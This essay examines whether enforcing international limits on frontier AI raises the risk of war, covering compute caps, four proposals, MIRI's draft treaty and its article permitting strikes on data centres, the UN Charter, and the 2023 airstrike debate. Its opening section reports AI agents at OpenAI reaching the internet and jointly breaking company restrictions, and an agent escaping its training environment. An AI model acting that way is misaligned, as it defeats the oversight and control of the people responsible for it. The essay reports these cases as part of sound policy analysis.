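# Could enforcing international limits on AI development raise the risk of war?

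## Proposed limits on AI development and ways of enforcing them

An international limit on AI development would be an agreement among states not to build AI beyond a stated size or capability, with some way of making states comply. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. Campaign groups, two members of the US Congress and the heads of one of the largest AI companies have proposed versions of one. Only some of the proposals cover what should happen to a country that refuses, which at the most extreme could mean bombing its data centres.

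The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their main concern is that it might become artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four dangers: people could lose control of AI that pursues its own goals, someone could misuse AI to make a biological weapon or cause other harm, great powers could go to war over it, or a regime could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards loss of control as the default result of building ASI soon. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that ASI would act on its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which people decide whether to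 fire. Many AI researchers think this forecast is too pessimistic, though the events of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an episode in July when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

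A worried country could limit AI development by passing a law, without a treaty, but it could then fall behind countries that didn't do the same. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its sealed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which many people expect to need a slowdown but no company can go first without losing ground to its rivals. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs have asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown. States face the same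 problem, with more to lose. A limit would need enforcing because each state would want the others to keep it but might gain by secretly breaking it.

### Why compute is the usual handle

Chips are easier to track than software, which anyone can copy and no satellite can see. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, and very few companies produce the hardware that supplies it. According to Miotti, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines TSMC needs, and the American firm NVIDIA designs most of the chips. The finished data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates through 2024 and 2025.

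Most proposals express their caps at least partly in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. A limit of 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, comes up repeatedly.

Compute limits are becoming less effective, however, as the cost of training a given model falls. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the early language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Miotti thinks that within a few years even ASI might take so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible. If costs keep falling like this, a cap in FLOP will have to be lowered over time to keep out the same capability. A lower cap would cover smaller sites and more countries, all of which would have to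 be monitored and might be accused of violations. The protest movement PauseAI (2024) goes further and suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips.

Miotti notes that Western countries and friendly democracies control this supply chain. That makes a limit easier to enforce, but it also means China could reasonably see the main enforcement tool as one its rivals control.

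### Four proposals compared

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded and for which Leahy and Alfour also write, wants a treaty that prohibits artificial superintelligence everywhere. PauseAI wants a treaty that stops the training of large models until someone can show that they are safe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarised their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, then introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on limits that change over time.

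| Proposal | What it caps | Whom it binds | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI treaty (Leahy and Alfour) | ASI; chips, data centres and other "precursors" come under regulation and monitoring | States that join, once enough have joined | Export controls, sanctions, tariffs, embargoes; a "right to self-defense" |
| PauseAI treaty | Training above 10^25 FLOP, above 10^12 parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) or beyond GPT-4's abilities, unless safety can be guaranteed | All UN member states | Silent |
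| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | ASI for good; other advanced AI until a regulator has rules in place | People and companies under US law | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
| Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) | Capability relative to people, in successive thresholds | AI labs | Silent |

ControlAI has given the most thought to countries that refuse to take part. Its treaty would take effect only after a critical mass of states had signed, so that no country restrains itself alone. Penalties would then apply to activities well short of building artificial superintelligence (ASI). Leahy and Alfour would consider export controls against a country for building data centres above a certain level, and sanctions or embargoes for automating too much of its economy or for putting general-purpose AI into its military command systems. Several governments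 want to pursue these activities for ordinary reasons. Leahy and Alfour add that states have a legitimate right to defend themselves against a country pursuing ASI. Self-defence is the standard legal ground for going to war, but they do not say who would judge whether the danger is real or what kind of force would be permissible. Miotti's essay for ControlAI goes no further than export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

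PauseAI lists nine ways to detect a forbidden training run, including tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and paying whistleblowers, but no way to respond to one. It would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. It also asks every UN member to sign, which assumes that none will refuse. Its cap dates from October 2024, and companies have since sold many systems better than GPT-4, so a treaty on these terms would now forbid training models like those already in everyday use.

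Enforcing the Sanders and Casar bill inside the United States would require only police, courts and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and companies would afterwards need a charter from the department. The bill defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that either beats human performance in most domains or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary set a lower threshold for performance, AI that can "match or exceed" people, which would also have covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

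The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these traits include a system's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Another is the capacity to automate AI research, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) observes that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do this. The objection that the ban would cover existing models is fair, and it matters more internationally than domestically. If other countries adopted the same rule, every state with a frontier lab would start out in violation.

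The bill would commit the United States to preventing ASI anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. The sponsors' summary lists no further steps if a foreign government continues anyway. How the United States would then respond is not yet a pressing question. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in the same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has since discussed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

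Altman and Brockman's proposal has the least detail on enforcement of the four. It would limit how capable ASI may become relative to people, loosening the limits as safety methods improve, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone crosses the next threshold. It would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal is presented as a starting point, but it does not yet bind anyone, least of all a government. Using perplexity also complicates verification, the process by which states check that others are keeping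 an agreement. A satellite can find a data centre, but an inspector needs access to a model to measure its perplexity.

This is still far from what OpenAI's leaders said in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for MIRI, is fuller than any of the four.

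### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement would normally begin with states declaring their large data centres and stocks of chips, and asking permission for big training runs. Other states would check these declarations against satellite images, electricity records and reports from informants. Inspectors would visit declared sites on a schedule. If the evidence conflicted with a declaration, a state could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects a violation.

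Someone must then decide whether a violation took place, which is a political decision as much as a technical one. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the Council's response. A serious AI limit would have to bind at least the United States and China.

The next means of enforcement is economic pressure. Export controls are national rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. For AI, they usually cover chips and chipmaking machines, but they can also cover models. According to Miotti, the US government used them in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to switch both off. Sanctions, tariffs and embargoes extend the pressure to the rest of the economy.

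The next step is sabotage, most likely through computer networks. An attacker might corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's cooling and power supply. Some strategists would rely on this step alone, without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects aimed at it. The last step is a military strike on data centres, chip factories or power stations.

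An enforcement crisis is a confrontation that begins when one state tries to make another comply with a limit. It can start at any of these steps, including when a state refuses an inspection. States need not take the steps in order, and their choice depends largely on breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break a limit and its possession of the forbidden capability. Sanctions often take years to hurt. If breakout takes three months, a government that believes another state has decided to break the limit will see little point in sanctions and will consider sabotage and military strikes early on.

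### Who is coercing whom

People who argue about whether enforcing limits on AI development would lead to war often have different conflicts in mind. One is between great powers that police each other. In this scenario, the United States and China both accept a limit and inspect each other, but each suspects the other of cheating. Because both have nuclear weapons, both know that military enforcement by either would be extraordinarily dangerous.

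Enforcement is different when great powers that agree with each other jointly pressure a weaker state that has not joined the agreement. That state probably cannot win a war or build its own chips, which makes the use of force against it more conceivable.

One power can also impose limits on a rival that has not agreed to them. American export controls on chips for China already do this without a treaty. Barnett and Scher describe an extreme version, a national project in which the US government races ahead and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A worldwide ban that the United States tried to apply before China had signed would also be an imposed limit, even if the motive were sincere concern for safety.

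Evidence about one of these conflicts does not easily apply to another. For example, an air strike on a small country's reactor is weak evidence of how China would respond to a strike on one of its data centres. ControlAI's treaty would involve the first two conflicts, and also the third if China did not join.

Military enforcement of a limit would also nearly always be preventive rather than preemptive. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, such as a strike on missiles that the enemy is fuelling. If no assault is imminent and the aim is to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, the attack is preventive. Bombing a data centre because it might produce ASI in two years would be preventive, and international law gives preventive attacks much weaker support than preemptive ones. The distinction is less clear when breakout is close,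 because a government that expected ASI within days, and expected it to be uncontrollable or decisive in war, might honestly describe its strike as preemptive.

### The question as a comparison

An enforced limit on AI development and a race without one could each cause a war. Whether enforcement raises the risk depends on how the chance of war with an enforced limit compares with the chance without it over the same years.

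The chance of war under a limit is roughly *r* + *c* × *e*, where *r* is the risk from whatever rivalry remains, *c* is the chance of a serious enforcement crisis, and *e* is the chance that such a crisis turns into war. As an invented example, suppose an unrestricted race carries a 10% chance of war, and a limit cuts the risk from rivalry to 4% but brings a 30% chance of a serious crisis. If one such crisis in ten leads to war, the total is 7% and the limit makes the world safer. If one in four does, the total is 11.5% and the limit makes it more dangerous. People who agree on every other estimate can therefore disagree about whether a limit raises the risk of war because they disagree about *e*. The formula also counts very unequal events as "war", from a raid on one building in a weak state to a nuclear war between great powers.

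Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated international halt, middling if governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and high both in a US race for dominance and in a world of mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgement, and Barnett and Scher favour the halt. The low rating also applies to a world where the main powers have already agreed to stop, so it is little guide to the risks of getting a reluctant power to agree or dealing with one that changes its mind.

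An enforced limit could lead to war by several routes:

- A state threatens force to make another comply, the other does not back down, and the first feels bound to carry out the threat.
- A state that expects the limit, or a rival's breach of it, to leave it weaker attacks while it still can, because of what theorists call a commitment problem: a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later.
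- Inspectors or intelligence agencies mistake a lawful data centre for a secret ASI project, or a suspect cannot prove its innocence, and a government acts on the error.
- Sanctions and export controls hurt a country so badly that it retaliates, perhaps against the places that make the chips.
- One state sabotages another's AI project, and the victim answers with something worse.

Without limits on AI development, states could also go to war over AI because each fears that another is about to win the race.

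## What a draft treaty says about using force

A limit on AI development could include, by design, a threat of force that a state feels bound to carry out. The most detailed text is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, and one of its fifteen articles authorises states to attack data centres. They offer the draft as an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. But it specifies who may attack, on what evidence, and what the attacked state is supposed to do afterwards. ControlAI's treaty leaves all three open.

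### What the draft bans and who decides

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in several other proposals. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate cap of 10^23 covers further training of existing models, since nobody can recall those already released to the public.

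Scher and colleagues set the caps this low partly because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. They cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year, so in about two years a training run at 10^24 could match one that takes 10^25 today. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods to slow this decline.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip, into declared sites open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. The draft permits clusters of this size outside declared sites because they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Three months before the draft was published, Scher's talk on the work in progress, *What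 Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), set the limit at eight chips, and the published draft says it may have to return to eight.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new step. Either could also veto the technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the rules. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen that decided by majority. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. The smaller council is probably more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, since neither would want other countries to outvote it on something this important, but it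 is much worse at settling disputes between them.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could tighten the training caps immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless the council extended it. A training run that was lawful when it began could therefore become a violation before it finished.

### From a complaint to a ruling

Article XI covers disputes between parties. It works in four steps:

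1. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the council.
2. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
3. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council and ask for a challenge inspection. The council can also have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions.
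4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include military strikes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. They chose five days because AI moves quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They hope states will find the process fast enough that they wait for a ruling before using force, though the draft sets no deadline for the ruling itself. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it believes its security depends on doing so.

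A prohibited training run could move much faster than this procedure. On the assumptions behind the draft's figures for 16 H100s, a data centre with 10,000 of them would pass the 10^24 cap in about 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. That alone would not be an emergency, because the model would have taken less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would be more worrying, because it could do more than forty times the permitted amount of training in the five days allowed for an explanation. A government that suspected such a site would be under pressure to act without waiting for the explanation.

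### What Article XII permits

Protective Actions include sabotaging AI development through computer networks, seizing chips, destroying AI hardware by military force, and disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. The last category could arguably cover a chip factory or a power station.

Any party may take these actions without the council's approval and without waiting for a ruling. It must have "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is working towards ASI in breach of the agreement's main articles, or "imminently intends" to. The draft does not define credible evidence or appoint anyone to assess it beforehand. The target may be another party, a company or a non-party.

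Evidence of a forbidden training run would be enough to open the way to military action. Under the definitions in Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A ministry that secretly trained an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as seeking superintelligence. The presumption is practical because satellites can't detect intentions and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But it also means that a state could face military action for a technical breach, and training any of dozens of existing models would have been one. The main protection left to the accused state is the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate.

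The draft treaty treats force as a last resort. Steps such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft does not define. Its whole case for acting early is that artificial superintelligence could arrive quickly and without warning. A government that accepted that case could describe almost any serious violation as time-sensitive, so skipping the earlier steps could easily become normal.

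Article XII then limits how a state may use force:

- It must keep harm to civilians and essential services as low as practical, "subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime, or pursuing wider military aims.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, though it may delay this for security reasons.
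- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, once someone has verified the surrender or destruction of the chips, or once it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

In return, the other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation, answer it with reprisals or sanctions, or call it aggression. The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties on the attacker as on any other violator.

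Some of the draft treaty's terms on using force could prevent a war. A government that has just lost a data centre to an air strike has to guess whether more strikes are coming, and it may mobilise or retaliate if it guesses wrong. If the attacker publicly names the target and says what would end the operation, the government has some reason to hold back. But this will help only if the government believes the attacker, who may have strong reasons to lie.

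### Why the drafters wrote force into the text

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement like this could leave force unmentioned, as similar ones often do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no article on bombing reactors. They include an article on force because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences of a violation. They also say an explicit article can set conditions that make force harder to misuse.

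MIRI adds that governments which understood the danger might attack ASI projects with or without a treaty. It argues that the agreement reduces the risk of war by offering inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to leave. This is reasonable, since a government that would have bombed a data centre on suspicion might instead ask for an inspection. But MIRI assumes that governments would be equally ready to attack without the treaty. Article XII could make some of them readier, by giving them a recognised justification and the other parties' promise not to retaliate. A state that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could cite ASI as the reason. The draft forbids such pretexts, but the attacker is the first to judge its own motives.

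Scher points out that a misaligned ASI would kill its builder along with everyone else, so a leader who believed this would need little deterring. Scher and colleagues therefore want military action to be available against actors who wrongly think that ASI would benefit them. But those actors would reject the premise of the strike. They would probably see it as an attempt by the existing AI powers to keep them weak, and respond to it as such.

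The draft's historical cases include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. These show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they do little to settle whether enforcing limits on AI would raise the risk of war. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent proves an approach is feasible, not that it will work.

### Where the procedure breaks down

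Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret training site in China. The United States complains, and China replies that the site is used for weather forecasting. The council could order an inspection or find a violation only if China agreed, because the draft has no rule that makes an accused member stand aside. China would face the same obstacle if it accused the United States.

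After that, a Protective Action is the main step the accuser can take under the agreement without the other's consent. Article XI is therefore least likely to produce a ruling between the two countries whose war would do the most damage. This need not lead to military strikes, since either country could live with its suspicion, impose its own sanctions or keep negotiating. The technical body would also give both governments everything it had collected, so they would have some of the same evidence. But an accuser that had exhausted the procedure could defend a strike by saying it had tried everything else.

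The review after an attack has the same flaw. If the United States struck the site, it could block any finding that the strike was unjustified. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the draft's requirements, so China could argue that the strike didn't meet them and retaliate. With the council deadlocked, each government could claim to be keeping the agreement while they fought.

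The obvious fixes all have drawbacks. If accused members could not vote, the accuser would be the only judge on a two-member council. Requiring the council's approval before any use of force would prevent a rash attack by one state, but it would also protect both members from any lawful enforcement. The fifteen-seat council in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies could rule against a great power but not make it obey, and the prospect of losing a vote might keep the United States or China from joining. Of the three, requiring approval would do the most to reduce the risk of war. However, a determined violation by either leading power might then go unpunished, and Scher and colleagues think that one such violation could end in human extinction.

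The council should work better against a third country, as long as the United States and China agree. They could approve an inspection, organise sanctions and delay any strike while the pressure took effect. If the country were an ally of one of them, they could deadlock again.

Leaving the agreement would also be dangerous. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, and they note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government that was leaving because it no longer trusted the other members would first have to give up its chips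 and equipment. It seems more likely to keep them and leave anyway. The remaining members would then have to decide whether to use force, which the notice period was meant to avoid.

### What the UN Charter allows

The draft's right to use force rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. This is a weak legal basis. According to its own notes, the earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was drafted by people who are not well-versed in international law, and the passage on self-defence is almost identical in both versions.

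Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII once it has found a threat to international peace, and states can defend themselves under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Chapter VII of the UN Charter fits better, because the Security Council could decide that an ASI project threatens international peace and authorise an attack, which would then be lawful. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it leaves the decision to the Council, while the draft's Article XII lets any party act alone. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should come before force, but a state can go ahead without the Council's consent. Requiring that consent would solve much of the legal problem of attacking a weak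 country with no powerful friends, especially if the United States and China had already agreed to act. It would not help against either of them, because each has a veto.

Self-defence is harder to apply. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre would have to argue that it was preventing one. International lawyers disagree about whether this is ever lawful. Those who read Article 51 strictly say that an armed attack must already have begun. Others accept a right to act first when an attack is imminent. They usually trace this right to the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that to justify the attack Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means,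 and no moment for deliberation".

A panel of senior statesmen that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted the wider view that a threatened state can strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. When the danger is more distant, the panel wanted states to take their evidence to the Security Council. It feared that a right of preventive attack would spread, and wrote that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". The International Court of Justice has not settled whether a state may act against an imminent attack. But in its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, it held that Article 51 does not let states use force beyond its limits to protect "perceived security interests".

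Most of the strikes that the draft calls "pre-emptive" would be preventive. The wider view of self-defence allows a strike when an armed attack is close, but Article XII can allow one when a state "imminently intends" to begin work aimed at ASI, which might be years before the system could harm anyone.

Supporters of the draft could reply that the old test suits armies better than AI. Troops massing at a border are visible, and the defender usually survives the first attack. With ASI, the last chance to act might come well before any harm, and there might be no defence afterwards. Daniel Bethlehem, a British lawyer and former legal adviser to the Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that judgements of imminence should consider how much damage an attack would do and whether there would be another chance to stop it. A government with good evidence of a nearly finished ASI project could use these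 factors to make a serious argument that the threat was imminent.

A self-defence argument would still need to identify an armed attack. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups that intend to kill people. The comparison would be fair if a state were building ASI to use against its enemies. But the draft is mainly concerned with ASI escaping the control of a government that meant no one any harm. That is closer to a catastrophic industrial accident than to an attack, and self-defence was not designed for accidents. International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. However, the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility don't allow this plea for breaches of the most basic rules, and the Commission's commentary counts the ban on aggression among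 them.

MIRI describes Article XII in one place as acknowledging a right to use force and in another as authorising it. The difference matters because the article can only acknowledge a right that already exists. Otherwise, the parties would be trying to create one by agreement, and it could apply at most between themselves.

### Consent, and states that never gave it

A state can consent to foreign military action on its territory, as governments do when they invite allied troops in. It is disputed whether a state can give that consent by treaty, years in advance, and be held to it after changing its mind. There are a few precedents, including the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of member states decides to.

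The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus is closer to Article XII. That treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited that clause when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup. Lawyers still argue over whether the clause permitted force, and Turkish troops remain in northern Cyprus. Article XII has stricter limits, including a ban on permanent occupation, but it too would rely on the attacker to observe them when the parties could not agree.

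The law is much clearer for countries that don't join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. A country that stayed out would have no duty under the draft to keep below 10^24 FLOP, admit inspectors or refrain from reprisals. If nearly every other state joined, the ban on ASI might in time become customary law and bind outsiders that had not persistently objected. Even then, other states would not be free to bomb a country for breaking the ban, because few breaches of international law give anyone a right to respond with force.

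Economic pressure on non-parties is less likely to be unlawful than a threat to bomb them. The draft would deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and states are generally free to refuse to sell things, subject to their trade agreements. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that where using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. If a strike on a non-party's data centre would be unlawful, the treaty's open warning of such a strike might be unlawful from the day the treaty took effect.

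A non-party hit by such a strike could also invoke Article 51, and its claim would be much stronger than its attacker's because it would have suffered an actual armed attack. Self-defence can be collective, so it could ask its allies to help. Some of those allies might have joined the treaty, and Article I would oblige them not to impede "reasonable measures" against ASI development in non-party states. They would have to decide whether the bombing was reasonable, and then whether to honour the treaty or the alliance.

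## Whether threatening force prevents war or provokes it

People were arguing about bombing data centres more than two years before MIRI published its draft treaty. The argument began on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

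### What the TIME article proposed

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large cluster of AI chips, other governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should say openly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity mattered more than avoiding an all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

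Some of the press took this as a preference for nuclear war, as in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. On 31 March, Yudkowsky replied that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He meant a conventional strike on the data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the other country would start a nuclear exchange, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

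The clarification fits what the article says, though Yudkowsky had caused some of the confusion. In a podcast earlier that year, he had wondered how the United States and China might come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later retracted the remark. The difference between conventional and nuclear bombs may not reassure the target much, since an airstrike on a Russian data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power either way.

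Yudkowsky also accepted that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that threatening to bomb a state that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. But he thought a plan that needed every country to volunteer was impossible. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

### The brinkmanship objection

A day after the article, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2023) published the best-known reply, *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Titotal asks readers to imagine that Xi Jinping has decided AI is about to kill everyone. Xi gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatens to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley if it doesn't.

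The post puts the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and then from others. They might speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence, and move data centres to places that bombs couldn't reach. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI research would have continued the whole time.

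The example is effective because Westerners who discuss such threats usually imagine their own side making them. But Xi's ultimatum is harder to make work than some of the threats a treaty would involve. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, distinguished deterrence, which warns someone not to act, from compellence, which demands that they do something. Compellence is generally harder because the target has to give way in public. Xi's ultimatum is compellence, as would be a demand that a great power outside the treaty shut down its existing data centres. Warning a country with no large data centres not to build one would be deterrence.

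In the comments, RobertM argued that such a treaty would aim to stop training runs, not to extract concessions, so a state that complied would have no reason to expect further demands. RobertM admitted that whether the target would understand this was a separate question. Daniel_Eth imagined governments starting with polite requests, then moving through diplomacy and sanctions to military threats, and using force only if all of these failed.

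Another commenter, Larks, compared the treaty to the law against murder, which ultimately rests on police who will shoot people who resist. The comparison is weak for nuclear powers because Russia, unlike a murder suspect facing the police, could destroy the countries that came to enforce the ban. A commenter called dsj added that most treaties don't rely on armed force. States comply because, if they didn't, other states would stop complying too or impose sanctions.

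The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obvious comparison, contains no threat to bomb countries that stay outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. A reader of a repost of Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that his defenders were describing his plan as a treaty with strong enforcement, even though it would also apply to countries that had never signed.

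Replying to RobertM, titotal compared two treaties that were identical except that one promised to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed countries. Their effects would differ, titotal argued, only if a nuclear-armed country started building data centres. The first treaty would then lead to nuclear blackmail once everything else had failed, while the second would leave its members with sanctions and a chip blockade.

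According to the same reply, though, the threat might work if an AI trained on a cluster the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then see large clusters as a kind of super-weapon. According to the original post, the threat could also make sense to someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks catastrophe is almost certain without it. So the objection is mainly to threatening governments that don't believe in the danger.

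### The case for a predictable threat

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He spends most of the essay arguing that such attacks are useless as well as wrong, since AI development would carry on without any one person or company. He contrasts them with the force behind a law, which people can avoid by obeying because they can learn what the rules are and who enforces them. He wants force under an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

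Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for its leaders, but he would accept the risk.

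This is a fairly favourable case for the threat, since it assumes that Washington and Beijing agree, and North Korea depends on China for most of its trade. The threat is still dangerous because North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, so the country could start a terrible war without using a nuclear weapon. The United States held back from bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, long before the country's first nuclear test.

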